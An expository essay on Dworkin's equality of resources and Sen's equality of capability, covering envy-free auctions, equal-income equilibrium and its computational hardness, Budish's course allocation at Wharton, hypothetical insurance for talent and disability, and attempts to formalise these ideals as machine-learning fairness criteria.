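# Equality of resources and equality of capability as notions of fairness, and whether they can be formalised

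## The question of what should be equal

Equality of resources and equality of capability are two accounts of what makes a distribution fair. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed equality of resources and the Indian economist Amartya Sen developed equality of capability, both publishing around 1980. Both accounts hold that justice requires people to be equal in something, but they disagree about what. Economists have since built a good deal of mathematics on these ideals. In 2017 two computer scientists proposed that people who design automated decisions, such as loan approvals, should try to formalise the two ideals too.

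The disagreement matters because people who are equal in one respect will usually be unequal in others. Dworkin (1981) observed in *What Is Equality?* that people with the same income will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives, and vice versa. An egalitarian therefore has to say which respect counts. Sen's (1979) Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?*, put the question in the form that philosophers still use. Answering it does not commit an egalitarian to pursuing equality regardless of other values. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, imagines an official from a Ministry of Equality who calls at the door to ask whether anyone is unusually happy today. Nobody wants such visits, and Cohen takes this as a reason to limit how far the state pursues equal happiness, but he thinks it leaves open whether happiness is the right thing to equalise.

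### Welfare and expensive tastes

The most obvious candidate is welfare, or how well a person's life goes by their own standards. Some philosophers measure welfare as pleasure, broadly understood to include any state of mind worth having for its own sake. Others measure it as the satisfaction of preferences, which can happen without the person ever finding out. On either measure, equality of welfare requires a society to move resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal.

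Dworkin rejected equality of welfare but gave a fair account of its appeal. Money is only a means, so equalising bank balances without regard to what the money does for people looks like a fetish. He then tested the ideal on a rich father drawing up his will. One of the children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third has expensive political ambitions, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in costly materials. A father who wants his children to be equal in welfare will leave both the blind child and the playboy more than the poet. Most people think he should do this for the blind child but not for the playboy. The politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between.

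To illustrate the playboy's claim, suppose two people have £600 to share and care only about drink. One likes beer and gets a unit of satisfaction from every £5. The other likes champagne and needs £25 for the same unit. For their welfare to be equal, the beer drinker must get £100 and the champagne drinker £500, which gives each of them 20 units.

John Rawls, the philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set off much of this debate, thought that result unfair. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he compares a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argues that citizens have some part in forming their own preferences. Those with cheap tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and it would be wrong to take from them to spare others the results of poor foresight. He grants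 that this is plausible only if people can revise their ends in light of what they expect to have.

Cohen's objection relies on that condition. He agrees that expensive tastes defeat equality of welfare. But an egalitarian could respond by compensating people only for welfare shortfalls that don't result from their own choices, a position Richard Arneson defended as equality of opportunity for welfare. This would help someone who needs heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel because they feel the cold more than most, but would give nothing extra to a playboy who cultivated his tastes. The champagne case is therefore an incomplete argument for switching from welfare to resources, because it only counts against paying for tastes that people chose, and many tastes are not chosen.

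Another of Dworkin's arguments does not depend on choice. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health and jobs, and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks that any busy, ordinary life is full of value, while Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks that such a life has little value. If someone asks them to rate their lives, Jack will rate his much higher than Jill rates hers. This is no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about life and hardly at all in the lives they lead.

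Dworkin thinks that a comparison relevant to distribution would have to consider how much each person can reasonably regret. Jill can reasonably regret lacking a fair share of the world's resources, but not lacking an unfairly large one. Nobody can therefore make the comparison without already knowing what a fair share is, which is what equality of welfare was supposed to define. Dworkin admits he cannot prove that no one will ever find a measure that avoids this circularity. The argument also applies most directly to people's judgements of their lives as a whole. His objection to equal enjoyment is milder. He says that people differ in how much they care about enjoyment, so a society that equalised it would make them equal in something that some of them value far less than others do.

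### Primary goods, and two ways past them

Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods instead of their satisfaction. Primary goods are the all-purpose means that a person needs whatever their plan of life. Rawls lists them under five headings: the basic liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. Everyone is to have the same liberties and fair equality of opportunity. For the other goods he proposes the difference principle, which requires a society to arrange its institutions so that the least advantaged have the best possible prospects. The simplest version of the principle measures prospects only by income and wealth over a lifetime, which a public authority can check in a way that it cannot check contentment. The champagne drinker gains no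 extra claim, because satisfaction is not part of the measure.

Outside the simplest version, deciding who is worse off is a technical problem. One person may have more income than another but less authority at work, so comparing them requires an index that weighs the two. The economists Roemer and Trannoy (2013) judge in their survey *Equality of opportunity* that Rawls never found a successful way to build that index.

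Sen thought the problem was more basic. He too used the word fetishism, accusing Rawls of treating goods as if they were themselves the advantage, whereas Sen saw advantage as a relation between goods and persons. A disabled person may have the same primary goods as everyone else and still be unable to get about. Sen did not think such cases were rare, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require. Rawls had set aside special health needs by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. In a footnote, he conceded that Sen's alternative might prove "an essential complement" to primary goods.

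Dworkin agreed with Rawls that people should be responsible for their tastes and that nobody deserves the luck of their birth. But according to Roemer and Trannoy, Rawls had made room for responsibility only by discarding people's preferences altogether, and Dworkin found a way to keep them. Dworkin also counted talents and physical powers as resources, though they are not on Rawls's list. *More Dworkin*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, adds that the two differ in aim, since Rawls's rules are meant to raise the position of the worst-off class, not to let people live the lives they choose.

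Dworkin argues that people should have equal shares of resources, which may then become unequal only through their own ambitions. A review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his examples of acceptable inequality, which include the gains of people who invest while others consume, or who choose more profitable work, but he considers inequality that comes from unequal endowments unfair. He describes equal shares using an imaginary auction in which everyone has the same purchasing power.

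Sen answers that people should be equal in their basic capabilities, meaning their ability to do certain basic things such as move about, meet their nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of their community. He later called the states and activities themselves functionings. He presented the idea as a partial guide to one part of morality and acknowledged that it has an index problem much like Rawls's, which each society would have to settle partly by its own conventions about what matters more.

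### Fairness as a formula

Both men's ideas became linked to computers only later, when banks, employers, schools and courts began to use machine learning. This software fits a rule to the records of past cases and applies it to new ones.

We can describe such a system with four symbols. Let $X$ stand for a person's features, such as income and repayment history, and let $A$ stand for a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. $Y$ is the true outcome, with $Y=1$ if the person would repay a loan, and $D$ is the decision, with $D=1$ if the bank lends. The system computes $D$ from $X$, and sometimes $A$, before anyone knows $Y$.

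Demographic parity is the condition that two groups, $a$ and $b$, receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

In practice one allows a small gap between the two sides. Equal true positive rates is the condition that the groups do equally well among those who would in fact repay:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

A lender can meet one of these conditions and miss the other by a wide margin. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group $a$ and 30 in group $b$ would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly these 90 people. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, which satisfies the second formula, but it would fail demographic parity because it would approve 60% of one group and 30% of the other. If it restored parity by making 45 loans to each group, it would have to refuse at least 15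 people in group $a$ who would have repaid and lend to at least 15 in group $b$ who would not.

Neither formula has a term for why 60 people in one group could repay and only 30 in the other, which Dworkin would want to know, or for what a loan would enable its holder to do, which Sen would ask about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* that some moral ideas do not translate into conditional probabilities at all, such as whether a person has any control over the trait that counts against them.

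*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) surveys the mathematical measures of fairness in use at the time and matches each with a notion from the social sciences.

| Measure | Condition on the decision | Notion they matched it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The rule makes no explicit use of the protected attribute | "Blind" treatment as a remedy for discrimination |
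| Counterfactual fairness | The decision would be the same if the person's protected attribute were different | David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals |
| Group fairness | Demographic parity | Collectivist egalitarianism |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar decisions | Individualist egalitarianism |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Rawls on equality of opportunity |
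| Preference-based fairness | Each group does at least as well under its own rule as under another group's | Envy-freeness |

Some of these matches are loose. Lewis's theory, for example, concerns reasoning about what would have happened, not justice. Rawls's place in the table is also open to dispute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan tentatively connect his view of opportunity with demographic parity. They call parity of error rates, which includes equal true positive rates, the hardest criterion to tie rigorously to any moral notion.

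Gajane and Pechenizkiy found that many of the existing measures did not correct for inequalities that arise from traits people had no say in. They proposed equality of resources and equality of capability as notions that would, and reported that the machine learning literature had considered neither. They offered no formula for either. They wrote that both ideals need so much information that an exact formalisation could prove difficult, and that Sen's equality of capability has the further problem that someone must identify which capabilities are valuable. They still thought the attempt worthwhile and called on machine learning researchers to make it.

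The gap they described was in machine learning, as of 2017. By Roemer and Trannoy's account, economists other than Sen had joined the debate from 1985 onwards. In the 1990s Roemer had proposed an algorithm for finding policies that equalise people's opportunities to reach a given objective. The table already included an idea related to Dworkin's test for equal shares, which asks whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle.

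### Three things "formalise" can mean

Whether equality of resources and equality of capability can be formalised depends on whether "formalise" means defining these ideals, computing them, or enforcing them.

Defining an ideal means stating a condition precise enough to determine whether any fully described society meets it. "Nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle" is such a condition. A theorist can do this without data, by supposing that every preference and ability is known, but must still make value judgements. "Equal capability" has no exact meaning until someone decides which capabilities count and how to rank two people when each is ahead on a different one.

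Computing an ideal means using existing records to work out whether its condition is met, or how far it is from being met. A tax office has records of people's incomes, but not of what they would have bought with the same money and a different body, or which journeys they could make but never do. The heavy demand for information that Gajane and Pechenizkiy saw in both ideals is a problem of computing them, and it could remain even if philosophers agreed on every definition.

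Enforcing an ideal means building it into one decision system as a constraint, so that a lender, for example, maximises profit subject to that constraint. The decision maker lacks power as well as information. A bank controls its loans and a care agency controls its hours of care, but neither controls wages, schools or the width of doorways. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe this difficulty for demographic parity, noting that equal decisions today need not lead to equal lives later. A bank that discouraged a random half of one group from applying would still satisfy demographic parity, since the formula covers only applicants. The same decision can also be worth different amounts to different people. A targeted advertisement may tell a wealthy reader about something useful to buy and steer a poor one towards a payday loan.

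## Dworkin's auction and the envy test

Dworkin opens the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981) with a story that explains what an equal share of resources is. Survivors of a shipwreck wash up on an uninhabited island rich in resources. They accept that nobody has a prior claim to anything there and that they should divide it all equally. They also accept a test of whether they have succeeded, which Dworkin calls the envy test. A division fails the test if any survivor would rather have someone else's bundle than their own, whether or not they actually feel envious.

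A survivor dividing the resources could pass the test by making identical bundles, but Dworkin thinks this would not be enough. Suppose the divider swaps everything on the island for a huge stock of plovers' eggs and old claret, and hands out equal baskets. Nobody prefers anyone else's basket, but a survivor who hates both eggs and claret can fairly complain that the divider ignored his tastes when choosing what went into the baskets.

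Dworkin therefore proposes an auction. Each survivor gets the same large number of clamshells, which nobody values for their own sake. The auctioneer lists every item on the island as a lot, and anyone who wants only part of an item, such as one corner of a field, can ask for that part to be listed separately. The auctioneer then proposes a price for every lot and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Even then, survivors may change their bids or propose new lots. According to Williams and Otsuka in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the process stops only when nobody wishes to repeat it.

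The result passes the envy test because everyone starts with the same number of shells, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. Williams and Otsuka quote Dworkin's remark that the auction would have no appeal if the survivors had come ashore with different amounts of money in their pockets. The auction settles only the starting position. Once the survivors begin to work, differences in talent and luck will bring envy back, and Dworkin deals with those differences through insurance.

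### Why price a share by what others give up

The auction measures a person's share by its opportunity cost, meaning what other people give up when that person has it. *Dworkin’s Auction* (2022), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, says that a fair share should respond to the tastes of both the people who get the resources and those who don't. Giving everyone the same things ignores the recipients' tastes, while giving everyone whatever would satisfy them equally ignores the tastes of everybody else. An auction reflects both, because people bid for what they want and pay more when others want it too. In the notes' example, a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming could be equal shares.

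This also gives Dworkin an answer about the champagne drinker with expensive tastes. On the island he gets the same number of shells as everyone else, and the more other people want champagne, or the land that grows the grapes, the less of it he can buy. A person with popular tastes will therefore do worse than one with unusual tastes. Dworkin accepts this because other people's wants help determine what an equal share is.

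### The theorem

Economists had been using the same test for more than a decade. Duncan Foley wrote about it in 1967, and Hal Varian studied its relation to equal budgets in 1974. In *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* (1985), Varian remarked that economists had already examined many of the ideas in Dworkin's article but had rarely managed to explain them to anyone else.

Suppose $n$ people divide a stock of goods $s$. Person $i$ receives the bundle $x_i$ and values bundles by a function $u_i$. The division is envy-free if, for every pair of people $i$ and $k$,

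$$u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_k)$$

An equal-income equilibrium adds a list of nonnegative prices $p$ and a budget $B$ that is the same for everybody. Each $x_i$ must be the best bundle person $i$ can buy with $B$, and the bundles must add up to $s$, so nothing is left over.

Every equal-income equilibrium is envy-free, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Person $k$ bought $x_k$ with the budget $B$, so $p \cdot x_k \le B$, and person $i$, who had the same budget, could have bought it too.
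2. Person $i$ bought $x_i$ instead, as the best bundle they could afford, so $u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_k)$.

A similar argument shows that nobody does worse than under an even split. The whole stock costs at most $nB$, so one $n$th of everything costs at most $B$, and anyone who preferred that bundle to their own could have bought it.

The equilibrium is also efficient, meaning no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If there were such a division, the person who gained could not have afforded their new bundle, or they would have bought it, so it must cost more than their old one. Everyone else's new bundle would be at least as good as their old one and so cost at least as much. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because both sets divide the same stock at the same prices.

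This proof assumes that people who like several bundles equally well buy the cheapest, a condition that *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) states explicitly. Without this condition, someone with no preference between two goods might buy the more expensive one and keep it from a person who badly wants it.

Neither the auction nor the envy test requires anyone to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. *On Environmental Justice Part II* includes the absence of such comparisons among the defining conditions of equal division, along with equal shares and efficiency. Avoiding them is a large part of the appeal for Dworkin, who had just argued that they cannot establish what a fair share is.

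### Eggs and bottles

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 eggs and 10 bottles of claret to divide. Ann values an egg at 3 and a bottle at 1. Ben values an egg at 1 and a bottle at 2. An even split gives each of them 5 eggs and 5 bottles, which Ann values at 20 and Ben at 15. This split passes the envy test because the bundles are identical, but it is wasteful, since both would gain if Ann traded two of her bottles for one of Ben's eggs.

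Ann and Ben now each get 10 shells, and every item costs one shell. Ann gets more value per shell from eggs, so she buys all 10, which she values at 30. Ben buys all 10 bottles, which he values at 20. Everything is sold, and each values the other's bundle at only 10. Ann's 30 and Ben's 20 are not on a common scale, so the gap between them is not evidence of unfairness. If all of Ben's values were multiplied by a hundred, he would still buy the same things.

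With values like these, where the tenth egg is worth as much as the first, the equilibrium is easy to find. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) describes the standard method, which solves a single optimisation problem. The problem may have several solutions, but each person gets the same value in all of them.

That uniqueness can disappear if people can have enough of something. Change the example so that Ann values her first 8 eggs at 3 each and any further eggs at nothing, and values bottles at 1 each. Ben is her mirror image, with bottles and eggs swapped. At least three sets of prices now clear the market:

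| Price of an egg | Price of a bottle | Ann buys | Ben buys | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 eggs, 2 bottles | 4 eggs, 8 bottles | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 eggs, 2 bottles | 2 eggs, 8 bottles | 26 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 eggs, 4 bottles | 2 eggs, 6 bottles | 28 | 20 |

All three outcomes are efficient and envy-free, and all start from equal budgets. But an even split would give Ann and Ben 20 each, so Ben takes the entire gain from trade when eggs are expensive, and Ann takes it when bottles are. Both therefore have good reason to care which prices the auctioneer happens to reach.

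Dworkin's stopping rule doesn't help, because at any of these prices at least one survivor would want the auction run again. The survivors could choose the division that maximises the product of their values, which here is the middle one. That would be a sensible rule, but they would have to adopt it as an additional principle, because neither equal shells nor the envy test implies it.

### Heath's objection

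In 2004 the philosopher Joseph Heath argued that Dworkin had misunderstood the auction. According to Heath, Dworkin treats the auction and the envy test as conceptually connected when they are not. Heath also thinks Dworkin overlooks how idealised conditions must be for the auction to work, and so wrongly concludes that equality creates a presumption in favour of markets. He regards both claims as inessential to the view that people should have equal resources.

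He is right that the auction and the test can give different results. An even split passes the test without any auction, and an auction among people with unequal budgets can fail it. Even an efficient division can pass the test when no auction with equal budgets would produce it. Suppose Ann and Ben have their original values, and Ann gets 7 eggs while Ben gets 3 eggs and 10 bottles. Ann values her own bundle at 21 and Ben's at 19, so she does not envy him, and he does not envy her. No trade would help one without hurting the other. But they would buy these bundles only if a bottle cost twice as much as an egg, and at those prices Ben's bundle costs as many shells as 23 eggs, while Ann's costs as many as 7.

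The best reply on Dworkin's behalf is that he always meant the auction to do more than pass the envy test. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* treat the test as a necessary condition of equality, and the story of the eggs and claret shows that Dworkin did not think it sufficient. He also thought people's shares should have equal opportunity cost, which explains what is wrong with giving Ben 23 eggs' worth and Ann 7. Equal budgets then guarantee that no one envies anyone else's share, by the two-line proof.

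*Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a partial converse from Varian (1974), who showed that a stronger condition, which rules out envy between groups as well as individuals, does lead to equal-income equilibrium. The connection is weaker than a conceptual link because it depends on the theorem's assumptions, but it is still a good reason to study the two together.

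The complaint about idealisation is harder to answer. The auction assumes, for instance, that people bid honestly. Suppose Ann knows Ben's original values and pretends that an egg is worth only 0.6 of a bottle to her. The market-clearing prices are then 0.75 for an egg and 1.25 for a bottle. Ben buys 8 bottles, and Ann gets all 10 eggs and the other 2 bottles. Her bundle is worth 32 to her instead of 30, and Ben's is worth 16 to him instead of 20. Ben values Ann's bundle at only 14, so he does not envy her, and the outcome passes the envy test despite her lie.

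Heath also seems right about the presumption in favour of markets. The theorem assumes equal budgets, so it does not support a market where budgets differ. It does not require a market either, since a computer that knew everyone's preferences could calculate the prices and distribute the bundles.

### Finding the prices

Dworkin's auctioneer adjusts prices until the market clears, but the auction has no specified time limit. Computer scientists have shown that in general this process may take far too long. Their results use a class of problems called PPAD, which always have a solution, but nobody knows a method of finding it that stays fast as the problem grows. Most computer scientists think no such method exists for the hardest problems in the class.

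Fast methods can find the auction prices when every extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last, but they fail once the value of extra units can fall, as it does for Ann after her eighth egg. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, proved that the problem is then as hard as any in PPAD, even if the auctioneer accepts prices at which supply and demand differ by up to about 9% for each good. Their proof allowed buyers to have different budgets. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, showed that the problem remains hard with identical budgets, with values that stop rising at a cap, and with gaps of up to about 11%. They describe these as the first results of the kind for equal-income equilibrium with divisible goods.

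Another way to relax the problem is to let people receive bundles slightly worse than the best they could afford. The 2026 paper on approximately optimal bundles reports that the division with the largest product of people's values, which a computer can find quickly, comes with prices at which everyone gets at least half the value of their best affordable bundle. Nobody knows whether a fast method could get close to the full value, and the paper proves that for a broad class of markets the answer depends on an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

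Braverman and colleagues found that, if the same conjecture is true, a related problem is hard. In that problem, people buy chances of getting items, and a lottery then gives each person one item, as when a city assigns children to schools. They also mention a fast but coarse approximation by Yan and Liu (2026).

These results all concern the worst case. They don't change the definition of an equal share, and for the values that Deligkas and his co-authors study, it is quick to check whether a proposed set of prices and bundles is an equilibrium. But the results do mean that a society could agree on Dworkin's ideal, know everyone's preferences, and still be unable to work out who should get what.

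### Goods that cannot be divided

Indivisible goods raise a more basic problem, because sometimes no price clears the market. If two people have 100 shells each and both want the only cow above everything else, both will try to buy it at any price up to 100 shells, and neither can afford it at a higher price. They could share the cow or draw lots for it, but many allocation problems rule out sharing and involve bundles that people want as a whole.

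*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) repaired the idea by making budgets slightly unequal. In its example, two people divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, and each can take two objects. Both have the same obvious preferences, so with equal budgets they would always try to buy the same things. Suppose one has 101 shells and the other 100, and that the big diamond costs 101, the small diamond 90, the pretty rock 10, and the ugly rock nothing. The richer person takes the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the poorer one takes the small diamond and the pretty rock. The extra shell, which the organiser can assign at random, determines who gets the big diamond but isn't enough to let that person buy both diamonds.

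The poorer person still envies the richer one, but would not if the big diamond were removed. Budish calls this "envy bounded by a single good" and proved that his method achieves it whenever budgets are close enough together. The method also comes close to guaranteeing each person their maximin share, the best bundle they could be sure of getting if they divided everything up and chose last. Letting one person choose everything they want first fails both standards, since that person would take both diamonds. Earlier theorems showed that such dictatorships are the only methods for this kind of problem that are always efficient and ensure that no one gains by lying.

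Even with unequal budgets, prices may not clear the market exactly. For a set of university courses, let $z_j$ be the number of students by which course $j$ is over or under its capacity, ignoring empty seats in courses whose price is zero. Budish proved that, if each student takes at most $k$ of $M$ courses, there are always prices at which

$$\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2} \le \frac{\sqrt{2kM}}{2}$$

At Harvard Business School, with $k=5$ and $M=50$, the bound is about 11. That allows an error of 11 seats in one course, or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of roughly 4,500 seats a semester. The bound does not grow with the number of students. Lying can still benefit a student, but the benefit shrinks as the market grows, because one student among thousands can hardly move the prices.

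Many business schools already gave students equal amounts of artificial money, but Budish argued that they used it wrongly. In a common system, students spread points over courses and the highest bidders get the seats. Suppose Alice has 1,000 points and truthfully bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on four courses, whose prices turn out to be 900, 250, 100 and 75. Every bid falls short, so she gets nothing, although her 1,000 points would have paid for her favourite course and her third choice. The system treats her unspent points as if they were worth something to her, but like the clamshells in Dworkin's auction, they are worthless afterwards.

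### Course allocation at Wharton

In 2013 the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, replaced its course auction with a system based on Budish's method. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's design and first year of use, with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester.

Students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. Second-year students receive a base budget of 5,000 tokens plus a random extra of at most about 80. First-year students get less, which the school's culture regards as normal. So the budgets are nearly equal only within each group. The computer then works in three stages:

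1. It searches for prices that nearly clear the market, given that every student gets the best schedule they can afford. In spring 2014 this took seven servers 48 hours and meant solving 4.5 billion small optimisation problems.
2. It raises the prices of overfull courses until no course exceeds its maximum capacity.
3. It gives every student 10% more to spend, but only on courses that still have empty seats. Within each year, those who had the smallest random extras choose first.

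When the system finished in spring 2014, the empty seats in courses with a positive price were worth 0.07% of the value of all seats. The good courses were also spread more evenly. The share of second-year students with no place in any of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32% in the last autumn of the old auction to 13% a year later. Among second-year students, the Gini coefficient for the total price of each student's schedule, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.36 to 0.22 between the two autumns and from 0.39 to 0.12 between the two springs.

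Under the new system, the share of students who gave one of the top two scores out of seven for fairness rose from 28% to 65%, and for satisfaction with their own schedules from 45% to 64%. These figures compare one year with the next, without a control group, and two of the study's authors stood to gain if Wharton sold the system. The study also could not measure whether envy had fallen, because bids in the old auction did not reveal what students wanted. But the changes are large and all in the same direction.

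Computing the prices has since become much easier, even though *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) had shown that Budish's problem is as hard as any in PPAD. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023), Budish, Gao and colleagues solved even their largest real cases in under an hour on an ordinary laptop, with no clearing error. Their method adjusts the prices of all courses together, then makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to students' budgets. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the method.

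The extra speed let the researchers use a program to search for false ratings that would get a student a better schedule. It found few or none at two of three schools. At the third, it found a simple trick that the researchers had missed in over a year of work, which involved courses that anyone can have for free. Students could claim to dislike a free course on their own schedule so that they seemed to envy a classmate. They would then gain from the rule against envy and still keep the course. The researchers changed the rule so that free courses no longer hide or create envy, after which the program found far fewer ways to cheat.

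The remaining difficulties concern people more than computation. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) objects that the method assumes students have roughly equal priority, and that Course Match requires a lot of them in reporting their preferences. Budish, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that students do not report their preferences perfectly. The prices guarantee each student the best affordable schedule according to the ratings they entered, which may not be the one they would have liked best.

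## Compensating for disability and lack of talent through hypothetical insurance

The clamshell auction divides things that people can transfer to each other. A survivor who is blind, or who can grow little food however hard they work, gets as many shells as everyone else but may still have a much worse life. Dworkin treats health and talent as resources, so the envy test has to count them, and it has to count effort too. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) explains that, under this test, someone envies a hard worker only if they would want the worker's crops together with the talent and work that went into them.

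### When skills differ

In 1974 the economists Pazner and Schmeidler showed that when people with different skills produce things, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free. For example, suppose there are two farmers, whom Dworkin calls Adrian and Claude. Adrian can grow 10 baskets of vegetables in a day and Claude can grow 2. Adrian would give up 6 baskets for a day off, and Claude would give up 4.

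Adrian's work produces more than his rest is worth to him, and Claude's produces less, so the efficient arrangement is for Adrian to farm all day while Claude rests. Unless Adrian gets at least 6 baskets more than Claude, he would rather have Claude's baskets and the day off. If he gets more than 4 baskets more, Claude would rather have Adrian's baskets, even with the work. No gap is both at least 6 and at most 4. (Claude could also work for nothing and give Adrian his crop. That is efficient too, since Claude could rest only at Adrian's expense, but Claude would obviously prefer Adrian's bundle.)

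The impossibility depends on people valuing their own time. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, proves that efficient envy-free divisions exist, under standard assumptions, when nobody can consume labour or other inputs directly. If neither farmer cared about days off, both would work, and 6 baskets each would pass both tests. Kranich doubts that the envy test is a suitable standard of fairness in such an economy. Most people also care about their time, so the result does not solve Dworkin's problem.

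### Why Dworkin will not auction talents

If each farmer keeps what he grows, Adrian has 10 baskets and Claude has a day off, and Claude envies Adrian. The survivors could try to prevent this by auctioning labour along with everything else. Adrian's day would then sell for the equivalent of 10 baskets, since its owner could get that much from it, and Claude's would sell for 2. With equal budgets, each man can spend the equivalent of 6 baskets. Claude buys back his own day and has enough left for 4 baskets. Adrian cannot afford the whole of his day, and at that price he would rather have vegetables than part of it, so he takes 6 baskets and works all day. Adrian now envies Claude, because he would prefer Claude's 4 baskets and day off, which he values at 10 baskets.

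In Dworkin's version, Adrian wants to write poetry. He farms so well that other people will bid heavily for his labour, and he has to outbid them for the right to do something else. He spends a large share of his shells on this right and, by Dworkin's account, gets little benefit from it because his poetry is mediocre. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented, and he leaves talents out of the auction to avoid it.

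Some critics deny that it is slavery. Brown reports Andrew Stark's argument that if people can control their tastes for work and leisure, Adrian merely has an expensive taste, and Dworkin thinks people should pay for their own expensive tastes. Brown replies for Dworkin that being able to choose an occupation and still have a decent level of income and leisure is part of the liberty people need to live by their own values, and that everyone has a right to it.

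Cohen Christofidis (2004), in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources*, disputes Dworkin's claims that the talented would envy the untalented in such an auction and that it would enslave the talented in particular. She also thinks he left the auction underdescribed. The farmers example partly supports her, because Adrian envies Claude only if he values a day off at more than 2 baskets. But people commonly want some time to themselves, so Dworkin was right to worry. She argues further that leaving talents out of the auction departs from the envy test and creates an inequality that egalitarians cannot justify. That would be a serious objection if Dworkin stopped there, since Claude would still envy Adrian and get no compensation, but Dworkin responds by offering Claude insurance.

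### Brute luck and option luck

The insurance scheme relies on a distinction between two kinds of luck. Option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person should have anticipated and could have declined, such as buying shares that then rise or fall. Brute luck is the outcome of a risk that was not a deliberate gamble, such as being hit by a meteorite. Dworkin thinks that people who lose a fair gamble have no claim to help on grounds of equality, because they accepted the possibility of loss in fair exchange for the possibility of gain. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who like risk could not live as they want. He admits that the distinction is a matter of degree. Smokers who fall ill, for example, may count as having taken a gamble and lost.

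Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. Suppose two people run the same risk of going blind and can buy the same cover at the same price. One buys it, the other doesn't, and both lose their sight. Their blindness is brute luck, but the difference in their incomes afterwards is option luck, because it follows from their choices about whether to insure.

People who are born blind never had the chance to insure against blindness. People also can't insure against having talents that others won't pay for, because by the time they are old enough to buy a policy, their prospects are already fairly clear.

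### How the insurance works

Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if they had been able to. His imaginary buyers have equal wealth and face equal risks. They know how common each misfortune is, but not whether it will happen to them. They also know their own values and attitudes to risk, whereas Rawls's imaginary choosers do not know their own plans of life.

The ignorance also stops people who expect to earn little from buying the most cover, which would ruin the market, as First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's book of that name, points out. When Dworkin applied the idea to health care, he let the buyers know everything that very good doctors know about risks, costs and treatments but, according to Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004), not who was more likely to fall ill. They would know how common sickle-cell disease is in the whole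 population, for example, but not that black people are more likely to have it.

To turn this into policy, a government estimates how much cover the average buyer would want, then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the claims as benefits. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 have a certain disability, and the average buyer would want cover of £30,000 a year against having it. Ignoring running costs, everyone pays a premium of £300 a year in tax, and each of the 10 disabled people receives £30,000. Equality of resources does not require the government to provide a treatment so expensive that the average buyer would not insure for it.

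Dworkin uses a second insurance market for earnings because he thinks the price of a person's talents is a matter of circumstances, since it depends on what other people want to buy. Buyers choose a level of income, and the insurer makes up the difference if they turn out to be unable to earn that much. He later applied the device to inheritance too, which Clayton describes as an extension of its original scope.

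Dworkin thinks that insuring for as high an income as possible would be a bad bet. Someone might insure at the highest level for a fixed premium and then turn out to have the talents of a film star. He would get no payout, because he could earn the insured income, and the premium would be so large that he could cover it only by acting in films. Dworkin calls the premium his "albatross", and here too he speaks of enslavement. He expects prudent buyers to insure for a decent standard of living but for less than the average income. According to Brown, Daniel Markovits calculated that anyone who insures at the mean already faces the danger of enslavement.

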